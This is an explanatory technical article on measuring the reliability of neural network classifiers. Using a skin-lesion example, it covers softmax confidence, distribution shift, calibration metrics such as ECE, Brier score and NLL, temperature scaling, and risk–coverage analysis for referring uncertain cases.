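# How to evaluate the reliability of neural network classifiers: accuracy, uncertainty and robustness

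## What does it mean for a classifier to be reliable?

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. Developers train it by adjusting the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the known labels of a set of examples. They then test it on examples they kept aside, and its accuracy is the share it classifies correctly. Researchers commonly compare classifiers by their accuracy on test images from the same source as the training images. A network can do very well on that measure and still assign high confidence to its mistakes, or lose much of its accuracy when the camera changes. Reliability is how consistently a classifier performs well across accuracy, uncertainty (whether its confidence scores can be trusted) and robustness (how much accuracy it keeps when the inputs change), including on data unlike its training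 data.

### From an image to a confidence score

Consider a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into four classes: naevus (an ordinary mole), melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (another skin cancer) and benign keratosis (a harmless growth). A photograph enters as a grid of pixel values. Successive layers of the network transform those values, and the last layer puts out one raw score per class, known as a logit. Logits can be negative or positive and have no fixed scale, so the usual next step is the softmax function, which turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes into positive numbers that add up to 1:

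$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest $p_k$, and the confidence is that largest value. With invented scores for one photograph, the arithmetic runs like this:

| Class | Raw score $z$ | $e^{z}$ | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naevus | 4.0 | 54.6 | 0.823 |
| Melanoma | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.111 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.041 |
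| Benign keratosis | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.025 |

The output is "naevus", with a confidence of 82%.

Because the exponential grows quickly, raising the naevus score from 4 to 6 while leaving the others unchanged increases the confidence from 82% to 97%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) argued in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that this fast growth is why networks are often highly confident in wrong answers. When they fed random noise into a small network for reading handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

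Softmax also has no option for "none of these", because the probabilities it assigns to the listed classes always add up to 1. Those probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so adding 10 to all four logits leaves them unchanged. High confidence therefore means that one class scored much higher than the others. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call confidence calibrated when it matches the proportion of correct predictions, so that about 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 are correct. Softmax does not guarantee calibration, so it has to be tested empirically.

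### Four ways to go wrong

Suppose a hospital trains the network on dermoscopy images, which are taken through a magnifying lens that cuts out reflections from the skin, and a second clinic then runs it on smartphone photographs. The network labels one melanoma "naevus" at 45%. The label is wrong, but the score is low enough to make a doctor look again. It labels the next melanoma "naevus" at 97%, and nothing in the output distinguishes this error from a correct reading. As Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a confident error gives false assurance and may go unquestioned, while a report of high uncertainty lets a person step in before anyone acts on the prediction.

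Over the following month, the clinic finds that the network is wrong far more often than it was at the hospital, because the images differ in lighting, distance and resolution. Then a patient arrives with a condition that appeared in none of the training images. All of the network's possible answers are wrong, but it still returns one, perhaps with 95% confidence.

Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*. They developed a classifier for the same four classes, using 11,259 images from two dermoscopy collections along with patient details, and tested it on 1,376 smartphone photographs from a separate collection. Averaged over five training runs, accuracy fell from 82.3% on held-out dermoscopy images to 66.0% on the phone photographs, where the network labelled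 43% of melanomas as naevi. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, before any correction, widened from 6 to 21 percentage points. Softmax confidence was also no lower on 362 images of diagnoses outside the four classes than on familiar images. It separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.502, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, though this check used only one of the trained networks.

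The difference in the mix of diseases explains part of the lost accuracy. Naevi made up 70% of the dermoscopy images but 18% of the phone photographs, while basal cell carcinoma rose from 5% to 61%. When Shakir and colleagues redrew both test sets with equal numbers of each diagnosis, the drop in macro-F1, a score that averages performance over the classes, shrank from 19 points to 15. The remaining 15 points combine the effects of the camera, the patients and any other differences between the collections.

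A larger test gave similar results for unfamiliar conditions. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) analysed a 2019 competition in which 64 teams submitted algorithms for recognising eight skin conditions. The test set also contained conditions missing from the training data, and the teams knew that such images belonged in a ninth category. The algorithms did better than a panel of 18 dermatologists on most of the eight conditions. On images of the missing conditions, they were right 6% of the time, compared with 26% for the dermatologists. The top 25 algorithms labelled 47.1% of those images as malignant, which in a clinic would lead to many needless biopsies.

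The same competition shows that test accuracy can greatly overstate how well a classifier would perform in practice, even on conditions it was trained to recognise. The best balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) was 82.0% on images from an older Vienna benchmark and 58.8% on Barcelona images that the organisers had collected to resemble clinical practice. Both cities had supplied training images, so the gap was not caused by testing on an unseen hospital. Conditions missing from the training data explain little of it, since excluding them raised the median algorithm's Barcelona score only from 42% to 49%, still far below its 68% on the Vienna images.

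### How test data can differ from training data

In-distribution data are test data from the same source as the training data. In statistical terms, the inputs $X$ and the labels $Y$ follow the same joint distribution in both. Departures from this go by different names according to what changes. Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *PLEX*, illustrate them with a training set of natural dog photographs:

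| Test data | What changes | Example | Desired output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-distribution | Nothing | More photographs of the same kind | The right label |
| Covariate shift | The look of the inputs; the right label is still on the list | A drawing of a dog | The right label |
| Subpopulation shift | Which subgroups of the known classes appear | Terriers only | The right label |
| Unknown-class input | The right label is not on the list | A coyote | A warning |

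The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift strictly, as a change in the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ while $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Most work on images uses a looser definition, in which the change only has to preserve the label, as with blur, compression or a new camera.

In a harsher form of subpopulation shift than the terrier example, the subgroup is entirely new. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth et al., 2022) gives the example of a classifier that separates apes from bears and is shown a kind of ape that was absent from its training set. The correct label is still "ape". For the same classifier, a meerkat is a "near" unknown-class input because it resembles the training data, while a photograph of a house number is a "far" one.

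A classifier can confidently label an input from a class it was never trained on, even when the input is very unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a network trained to tell cats from dogs. Training rewards only features that separate cats from dogs, not features that set airplanes apart from both. If an airplane happens to have some of the features that mark a dog, the network can confidently output "dog", even though the picture looks like neither animal.

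The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) is ambiguous because papers use it for both covariate shift and unknown classes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* includes both. *COOkeD* (2025), which proposes a detection method, includes only new classes and treats covariate-shifted images as in-distribution because a classifier should be able to label them. An earlier survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), describes this as the mainstream view in detection research but notes that some detectors aim to reject covariate shift too. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) cites proposals to decide individually whether each covariate-shifted image counts as OOD, one of which uses the model's own predictions. Tran and colleagues use OOD for any departure from the training distribution and call the detection of new classes "open set recognition". Farquhar and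 Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, distinguish four meanings of the term and warn that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when it holds only in limited cases.

The two main meanings of "out-of-distribution" (OOD) can reward opposite behaviour. A robustness test rewards a classifier for labelling a blurred photograph of a dog "dog", while a detection test that counts every shifted image as OOD rewards rejecting the photograph. An unknown-class input has no correct label among the classifier's classes, so a paper that reports "OOD accuracy" for an ordinary classifier must mean covariate or subpopulation shift. From here on, "OOD detection" refers only to flagging unknown-class inputs.

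### Competing definitions of reliability

Tran and colleagues borrow the term "reliability" from reliability engineering and define a reliable model as one that works consistently across real-world settings. They divide reliability into three areas. Uncertainty covers whether confidence matches accuracy, whether the model can hand doubtful cases to a person, and whether it can detect new classes. Robust generalisation covers the quality of predictions on in-distribution data and under covariate and subpopulation shift. Adaptation covers how well the model learns from a few new labelled examples and how well it chooses which examples to label. They evaluate these areas with ten types of task over 40 image and text datasets.

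What sets the definition apart is a further demand: one model must do well in all three areas as it comes, without anyone tuning it for each task. Their reason is that research had split into separate contests. Methods for open set recognition, for example, often improved that one skill at the expense of others. A clinic runs one classifier, and it gets little from a score that only a specially adjusted version could reach. (Plex, the pair of large pretrained models they built to meet the demand, comes up again below.)

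*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) draws on government guidance and regulation on AI to identify five properties: in-distribution accuracy, robustness to distribution shift, adversarial robustness, calibration and OOD detection. These mostly overlap with Tran and colleagues' list, but they leave out adaptation and include adversarial robustness, which is the accuracy a classifier keeps when an attacker makes small changes to the input to cause errors. None of Tran and colleagues' ten task types involves such an attack.

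Corso and colleagues also measure robustness as accuracy on the shifted data divided by accuracy on in-distribution data. This ratio separates robustness from accuracy, so used alone it can favour a less accurate classifier. For example, a classifier that falls from 90% to 72% scores 0.8, while one that falls from 60% to 54% scores 0.9, even though the first is more accurate on both kinds of data.

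We use "reliability" to cover accuracy and the first two of Tran and colleagues' areas, uncertainty and robust generalisation. They include in-distribution accuracy in robust generalisation, but we treat it separately so that we can ask whether a gain in accuracy also improves the other qualities. We leave out adaptation because it concerns how a model learns from new labels, and our question is how far to trust a classifier that has finished training. We include adversarial robustness as a severe form of robustness.

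### Preventing errors and detecting those that remain

Most of the damage in the clinic comes from what Jaeger and colleagues call silent failures, which are wrong answers mistaken for right ones. There are two ways to reduce them. Better training can prevent errors, and robustness benchmarks measure this by reporting accuracy under many kinds of shift. The clinic can also detect the remaining errors by setting a threshold on a confidence score and sending every case below it to a doctor. Jaeger and colleagues call these "two sides of the same coin", and a made-up comparison shows why neither is enough on its own.

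A more accurate classifier can produce more silent failures, which are errors made with high confidence and so never referred to a doctor. Suppose two classifiers each label 1,000 lesions and refer the same number of correct answers to the doctor. Classifier A is right on 900 and has low confidence on 80 of its 100 errors, so 20 errors are not referred. Classifier B is right on 950 but has low confidence on only 15 of its 50 errors, so 35 are not referred. Measuring only how well errors are detected can also mislead. Jaeger and colleagues warn that a method that harms the classifier may add mistakes that are easy to detect, which improves the detection score even though the system is worse.

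Detection can leave many cases for a specialist, as Shakir and colleagues' results show. Using dermoscopy data alone, they fitted a rule that accepted the network's answer only when a combination of uncertainty signals was low enough. On dermoscopy images, the rule accepted 32% of cases, and 97.9% of those answers were right. On the phone photographs, it accepted 11.5%, and 93.0% were right. Accepted errors therefore made up less than 1% of all the phone photographs, whereas the network was wrong on a third of them when it answered every case. But a specialist would have had to deal with nearly nine in ten of the photographs.

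When an input belongs to an unknown class, no answer on the list is correct, so the only defence is to detect the input. Under covariate shift, the network may still answer correctly, so a warning is not always useful. A warning about a blurred photograph may save a patient if the network has mislabelled it, but otherwise just takes up a doctor's time. Jaeger and colleagues therefore argue that, where the aim is to catch a classifier's failures, researchers should judge a confidence score by how well it picks out that classifier's mistakes, not by whether it can tell that an image came from a different distribution.

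## How is the quality of a model's probabilities measured?

Nobody can check an 82% forecast on a single photograph, because the lesion either is a naevus or it isn't, so researchers judge many forecasts together. The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) score each forecast against the true label and average the results. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions of similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. ECE can rank two models in the opposite order from the Brier score or NLL.

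### Scoring each forecast

Suppose a model gives class $k$ the probability $p_{ik}$ on example $i$, and let $y_{ik}$ be 1 if $k$ is the true class and 0 otherwise. Over $n$ examples and $K$ classes, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the two. The NLL looks only at the probability $p_{i,c_i}$ that the model gave to the true class $c_i$:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik}-y_{ik})^2 \qquad\qquad \text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_{i,c_i}$$

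Lower is better for both the Brier score and the NLL. The network in the earlier example gave 82% to naevus and 11% to melanoma. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.01 and an NLL of 0.2 if the lesion is a naevus, and 0.37 and 2.2 if it is a melanoma. Some papers, including *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025), don't divide the Brier score by $K$, so their two-class scores are twice as large.

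Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. For two classes and the Brier score, this takes one line of algebra. If an event has true probability $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when $p = q$, so either exaggerating or hedging worsens the expected score.

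The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) treat confident errors differently. A two-class Brier score cannot exceed 1 on any example, but the NLL has no upper limit. It is 2.3 when the model gives the true class a probability of 10%, 4.6 at 1% and 6.9 at 0.1%. If the model gives the true class a probability of exactly zero on even one example, the average NLL over the test set is infinite. For this reason, *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of methods for correcting a trained model's probabilities, ranks those methods by Brier score. Whether the unlimited penalty is a defect depends on how much a confident error harms the people who rely on the model.

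### Computing the expected calibration error

ECE sorts predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here are ten invented predictions in bins of width 0.2. The two lowest bins are empty.

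| Bin | Confidence of right answers | Confidence of wrong answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.45, 0.55 | none | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.65, 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.85, 0.89, 0.96 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Adding up the last column gives an ECE of 0.27. The model is underconfident in the lowest occupied bin and overconfident in the highest, and the absolute value keeps those two errors from cancelling. If all ten predictions go into one bin, the errors do cancel, and the ECE drops to 0.07, the difference between the average confidence of 0.77 and the accuracy of 0.70. With bins of width 0.1, the same predictions give an ECE of 0.37.

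### How a useless model can win

On a test set with equal numbers of two classes, one model might assign 50% to each class for every example, which is no better than guessing. Another might always assign 90% to the class it predicts and be right 85% of the time, whichever class it predicts.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
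| 90% confident, right 85% of the time | 85% | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.435 |

The second model's Brier score is $0.85 \times 0.1^2 + 0.15 \times 0.9^2 = 0.13$, and its NLL is $-0.85\ln 0.9 - 0.15\ln 0.1 = 0.435$. Both are better than the first model's, and only its ECE is worse.

In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues point out that the easiest way to calibrate any classifier is to replace all its outputs with the class frequencies. This works even when the classes are unbalanced. In the skin-lesion experiment described earlier, 70% of the dermoscopy images showed naevi, so a program that ignored the images and returned "naevus, 70%" every time would have had an ECE near zero.

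Published methods can lower the expected calibration error (ECE) while making a classifier less accurate. Guo and colleagues tried histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin, on a 152-layer network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The ECE fell from 5.5% to 4.4%, but the error rate rose from 22% to 48%, so a paper that reported only the ECE would have presented the result as an improvement.

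### Calibration error and information

A proper scoring rule catches this because it measures two things at once. Let $f(X)$ be the model's forecast and let $C$ be the true class frequencies among all inputs that receive that same forecast. The expected score then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{expected score} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[d(f(X),C)\bigr]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[e(C)\bigr]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

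The calibration error is the distance between the forecasts and the actual label frequencies among inputs that receive those forecasts. For the Brier score this is a squared distance, and for the NLL it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The refinement error is the uncertainty about the label that remains once someone knows the forecast and the label frequencies that go with it. It is low when the forecasts carry a lot of information about the label.

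The coin-tossing model has no calibration error, so its whole Brier score of 0.25 is refinement error. For the other model, the calibration error is $(0.90-0.85)^2 = 0.0025$ and the refinement error is $0.85 \times 0.15 = 0.1275$. Its NLL of 0.435 splits into a calibration error of 0.012 and a refinement error of 0.423. On both scores, its calibration error is much smaller than its reduction in refinement error relative to the coin-tossing model.

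In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues proved that the refinement error equals the score a model would get after the best possible correction of its probabilities, and that the calibration error is the amount by which that correction lowers the score. Both parts can therefore be estimated in practice by correcting the probabilities using held-out data. The drop in the score estimates the calibration error, and the score that remains estimates the refinement error. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how close the correction is to the best possible one. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) describes estimating the NLL's calibration part as an open challenge and offers a general estimator whose bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

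Berta and colleagues tracked the calibration and refinement parts of the loss while training an 18-layer network to classify small photographs. The two parts reached their minimums at different times. Developers commonly stop training when the total loss on held-out data is lowest, but in this experiment neither part was at its minimum at that point. They propose stopping when refinement is best and correcting the calibration afterwards.

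### Why ECE is unstable

ECE approximates the average gap between a forecast and the true frequency at exactly that forecast. A network rarely outputs the same number twice, so that frequency can't be observed directly, and ECE groups forecasts into bins instead. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out that the average gap itself can jump when the forecasts barely change. Suppose half of a set of lesions are melanomas and a model gives every lesion a 50% probability of melanoma, which is perfectly calibrated. If the forecasts fall to 49.9% for the benign lesions and rise to 50.1% for the melanomas, the true calibration error rises from 0 to 0.499, because every lesion at 50.1% is a melanoma and none at 49.9% is. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) cites a proof that a model can be arbitrarily close to a calibrated one and still have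 an error near one half.

This example is contrived, and some evidence suggests that trained networks do not behave like it. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version of ECE that smooths the logits, so its value cannot jump. In initial experiments on pretrained image classifiers, ordinary binned ECE stayed close to this smoothed version.

The choice of bins is a bigger problem in practice. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) notes that networks are usually very confident, so with 10 to 20 equal-width bins, one or two bins near the top typically account for most of the ECE. Within such a bin, overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel, as they did when the ten invented predictions shared one bin.

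Narrower bins reduce the cancelling between overconfident and underconfident predictions, but leave fewer predictions in each bin. Sampling noise then inflates the measured calibration error, because the gap between accuracy and confidence is taken as an absolute value, so random misses in either direction add to it. If a bin holds 20 predictions, all made at 80% confidence and each right with probability 0.8, the calibration is perfect, but the observed accuracy will miss 80% by about 7 percentage points on average. With 2,000 predictions, the average miss is 0.7 points.

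Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulating models whose true calibration error they knew. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model with the same distribution of confidences as a real image network, and drew a million samples of 200 predictions each. The standard ECE with 15 equal-width bins was systematically large, although the true error was zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so it most affects comparisons between well-calibrated ones. With plentiful data, ECE can instead underestimate the error, because wide bins hide real errors. The best number of bins grows with the size of the test set.

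A biased measure can lead developers to choose the wrong correction method. For each of ten image networks, Roelofs and colleagues identified the best of three methods by a careful estimate of the true error. Choosing by standard ECE gave the same method for three networks, while choosing by a variant of ECE gave the same method for seven. The variant uses equally filled bins, and as many of them as it can while accuracy still rises from bin to bin.

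ECE also covers only the class that the model ranks first. When the lesion network outputs 82% naevus and 11% melanoma, ECE tests only the 82%. It does not test whether 11% of such lesions are melanomas, although a doctor deciding on a biopsy may care most about the melanoma probability.

### Adaptive, classwise and smoothed variants

Adaptive versions set the bin edges so that each bin holds the same number of predictions. Roelofs and colleagues found that this lowered the bias of every binned estimator they tried. Nixon and colleagues found that it made rankings of correction methods less sensitive to the number of bins.

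Classwise versions test all the probabilities. They bin the predictions for each class separately, compute a calibration error per class, and average:

$$\text{classwise ECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_{mk}|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{freq}(B_{mk})-\text{conf}(B_{mk})\bigr|$$

Here $B_{mk}$ is the $m$-th bin for class $k$, $\text{freq}$ is how often $k$ was the true class in that bin, and $\text{conf}$ is the average probability the model gave it. Classwise error and ECE can differ greatly. On ImageNet, Nixon and colleagues found that histogram binning cut the ECE from 0.067 to 0.015, but the classwise error only from 0.224 to 0.181. Histogram binning adjusts almost exactly what ECE measures, so ECE overstates how much it improves calibration.

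With many classes, most of the probabilities are close to zero and dominate the average. Some versions therefore count only probabilities above a threshold such as 0.01. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020), Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues tested a thresholded, adaptive, classwise version and found that its ranking of models changed with the threshold and the number of bins.

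Smoothed versions do away with hard bin edges. The smooth calibration error analysed in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) weights the difference between outcome and forecast by a function $w$ of the forecast, and takes the worst case over all functions that stay between −1 and 1 and change only gradually:

$$\max_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[w(f(X))\,(Y-f(X))\bigr]$$

A gradual function has almost the same value at 49.9% as at 50.1%, so in the melanoma example this measure is at most 0.0005, compared with 0.499 for the ordinary calibration error. The paper also shows that a model is close to a calibrated one if the sum of its binned ECE and the width of the widest bin is small, whereas a low binned ECE alone does not guarantee this.

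Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, tested many of these estimators on the predictions of 344 real classifiers of tabular data. They generated new labels from a known calibration curve so that they could compute the true calibration error exactly. Their own estimator fits a correction on part of the test data and measures how much it helps on the rest. A poor fit can only miss some of the error, so the estimate is too low on average.

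With two classes, most estimators that used the same data for fitting and measuring were too high in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the new kind. Even so, plain ECE with 15 equally filled bins was statistically tied with the default version of the new estimator on the usual absolute error. The new estimator was clearly better with more than two classes, where the existing kernel-smoothing estimator was too high in 99% of trials. The new estimator's result there was typically about 72% of the true absolute error, so even the best available estimate tends to be too low.

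### Do the metrics agree?

*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) examined whether the choice of metric changes which networks look best. The study evaluated 117,702 trained image networks (39,234 designs, each trained on three datasets) with 102 measurements, including the Brier score, the NLL and several kinds of calibration error with 5 to 500 bins. It compared the rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

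Most of the metrics, including plain ECE despite its known flaws, ranked the networks in a similar order. The classwise errors agreed less well with the others. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the classwise error with equally filled bins tended to rank networks in the opposite order from other widely used metrics, and Tao and colleagues concluded that this metric may be unreliable.

This conflicts with the advice of Nixon and colleagues to measure calibration class by class. Disagreement with the other metrics does not by itself show that classwise error is unreliable, since many of them test only the top class and could miss the same errors. But Tao and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation. When bins are filled equally, most of them hold tiny probabilities, and one bin may have to cover nearly all the substantial ones. This would be worse on the reduced ImageNet, which has 120 classes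 and only about 25 test images for each. The problem faded on a dataset with ten classes. Classwise errors are probably worth reporting when there are few classes and many test images per class, as there often are in medicine.

The number of bins mattered much more after temperature scaling, the correction described next. Without the correction, ECE rose only modestly with more bins. With it, the typical ECE doubled at 100 bins and was five times as large at 500, and the ranking at 500 bins was almost unrelated to the ranking at 100. Sampling noise would produce this pattern. Once the correction has removed most of the real error, noise makes up most of what is left, and dividing 8,000 test images among 500 bins leaves an average of only 16 predictions per bin. Tao and colleagues recommend reporting the ECE of corrected models at a range of bin numbers.

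### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a trained network by dividing all its logits by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j/T}}$$

The lesion network's logits were 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. Dividing them by $T = 2$ gives 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the confidence in "naevus" falls from 82% to 57%. At $T = 0.5$ it rises to 98%. As $T$ grows, all four probabilities approach 25%. Dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is largest, so the predicted class stays the same for every input, and so does the accuracy. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proved that no other linear transformation of the logits guarantees this. The division is also reversible, so the forecasts keep all their information and only the calibration error can change.

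Developers choose $T$ by minimising the NLL on labelled examples that the network did not train on. This is easy to calculate because the NLL has a single minimum as long as the network gets at least one of those examples wrong. If the network gets them all right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which makes it totally confident in every answer. Mattei and Loureiro warn that this can happen just because the set is too small, and they mention forbidding temperatures below 1 as one safeguard.

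A 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues made the method standard. Work from 2005 had found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems, but the paper reported that newer networks no longer did. Its main illustration compared LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Network and data | Error rate before and after | ECE before → after | NLL before → after |
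| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 44.9% | 4.9% → 2.0% | 1.664 → 1.656 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 27.8% | 16.5% → 1.3% | 1.498 → 1.044 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 22.3% | 5.5% → 1.9% | 0.896 → 0.866 |

The newer network made far fewer errors on CIFAR-100 but was much more overconfident, and adjusting its probabilities with a single fitted number removed most of the excess confidence. Guo and colleagues also found that late in the training of a similar network, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test NLL got worse. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can lower the loss further by raising the network's confidence, which then also rises on images it gets wrong. They did not claim to have proved that this causes the overconfidence, and their results are for the networks of 2017.

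Mattei and Loureiro trace this one-number adjustment to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether two-class forecasts were calibrated.

Better corrections now exist. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, judging each by how much it improved the Brier score. Structured matrix scaling performed best on multiclass problems. It adjusts each logit using all the others, with strong penalties against overfitting. In the 20 multiclass vision experiments, it beat about 95% of the competing methods on average, while the uncorrected outputs beat fewer than 20%. Without the penalties, it barely improved on temperature scaling. Methods based on bins tended to score well on ECE but often worsened the Brier score. On two-class tabular problems with older kinds of model, no method consistently beat leaving the outputs uncorrected.

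### Comparing models before and after correction

Because the correction is so easy to apply, comparing uncorrected models can be misleading. Suppose, again with two balanced classes, that one model is right 80% of the time at 80% confidence and another is right 85% of the time at 99% confidence.

| Model | NLL before | Fitted temperature | NLL after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% confident, right 80% of the time | 0.500 | 1 | 0.500 |
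| 99% confident, right 85% of the time | 0.699 | 2.65 | 0.423 |

Before correction, the more accurate model has a higher NLL than its rival, and slightly higher than the 0.693 that comes from giving each of the two classes a probability of 50%. After correction, its NLL is clearly the lowest of the three.

Ashukha and colleagues found such a reversal in real networks. They studied ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, and tested whether it helped to also average predictions over altered copies of each test image. On ImageNet, this extra averaging made the NLL worse before temperature scaling but better after it. Several more elaborate methods for estimating uncertainty also lost much of their apparent advantage over ordinary networks once every model used its best temperature. In a larger study, Tao and colleagues also found that the ECE ranking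 of network designs before temperature scaling had almost no correlation with the ranking after it.

The uncorrected figures still matter because they describe what a clinic gets if it installs the model as supplied and has no labelled images of its own for fitting a temperature. Comparing them with the corrected figures also shows how much the results depend on the correction, which matters because a temperature fitted on one hospital's images may not suit another's. The corrected figures are the better guide to which model carries more information.

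The corrected figures are fair only if the temperature is fitted on different examples from those used to measure the result. Ashukha and colleagues split the test set in half at random, fit the temperature on each half and score the other, then average over five splits. Because this holds back no training data for calibration, they can compare networks trained on the whole training set.

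## How well does confidence separate right answers from wrong ones?

Suppose a network makes every prediction at 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help a clinic decide which doubtful cases to send to a doctor, because it is the same for every case. Another network is also right 80% of the time overall, but makes half its predictions at 99% confidence and half at 61%. It is right 99% of the time on the first half and 61% on the second, so it is just as well calibrated, and 39 out of 40 of its errors fall in the low-confidence half.

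Calibration depends on the values of the confidence scores, while catching errors depends only on their order. Halving every score would ruin a network's calibration, but any given number of referrals would still catch the same errors. The Brier score and the NLL depend on both calibration and order, so neither measures the quality of the order alone.

### Failure AUROC

Failure AUROC is the usual measure of how well confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The network that always reports 80% scores 0.5, the chance level, and the one that reports 99% or 61% scores about 0.80.

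Failure AUROC does not account for the number of errors, so extra errors that are easy to spot can raise it, which is the weakness mentioned earlier. Suppose a network is right on 900 of 1,000 images and has a failure AUROC of 0.80. After a change in training, it gets 100 more images wrong, all with lower confidence than any correct answer, while the old errors keep their place in the confidence ranking. The failure AUROC is now the average of 0.80 for the old errors and 1 for the new ones, which is 0.90. But the clinic still misses the same confident errors as before, and it must also refer 100 images that the network used to get right.

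### Tracing a risk–coverage curve

A clinic that refers every case below a confidence threshold is using selective classification. Coverage is the share of inputs it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Lowering the threshold step by step gives a value of each at every step. Here are ten invented predictions, in order of confidence:

| Threshold | Prediction at that confidence | Coverage | Selective risk | Accepted and wrong, as a share of all ten |
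| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | wrong | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 0.96 | right | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.93 | right | 30% | 33% | 10% |
| 0.90 | right | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 0.86 | right | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.81 | right | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| 0.75 | right | 70% | 14% | 10% |
| 0.68 | right | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 0.57 | wrong | 90% | 22% | 20% |
| 0.44 | wrong | 100% | 30% | 30% |

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. With a good confidence score, the curve starts near zero and climbs as the clinic accepts less confident predictions. Here it starts at 100% because the most confident prediction is wrong. Pairing each right prediction with each wrong one gives 21 pairs. The right prediction has the higher confidence in 14 of them, so the failure AUROC is 14/21, or about 0.67.

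AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, summarises all the thresholds by averaging the selective risk column. Here it is 0.324, and lower is better. AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve, uses the last column instead. Joining those points with straight lines, starting from zero, gives an area of 0.115.

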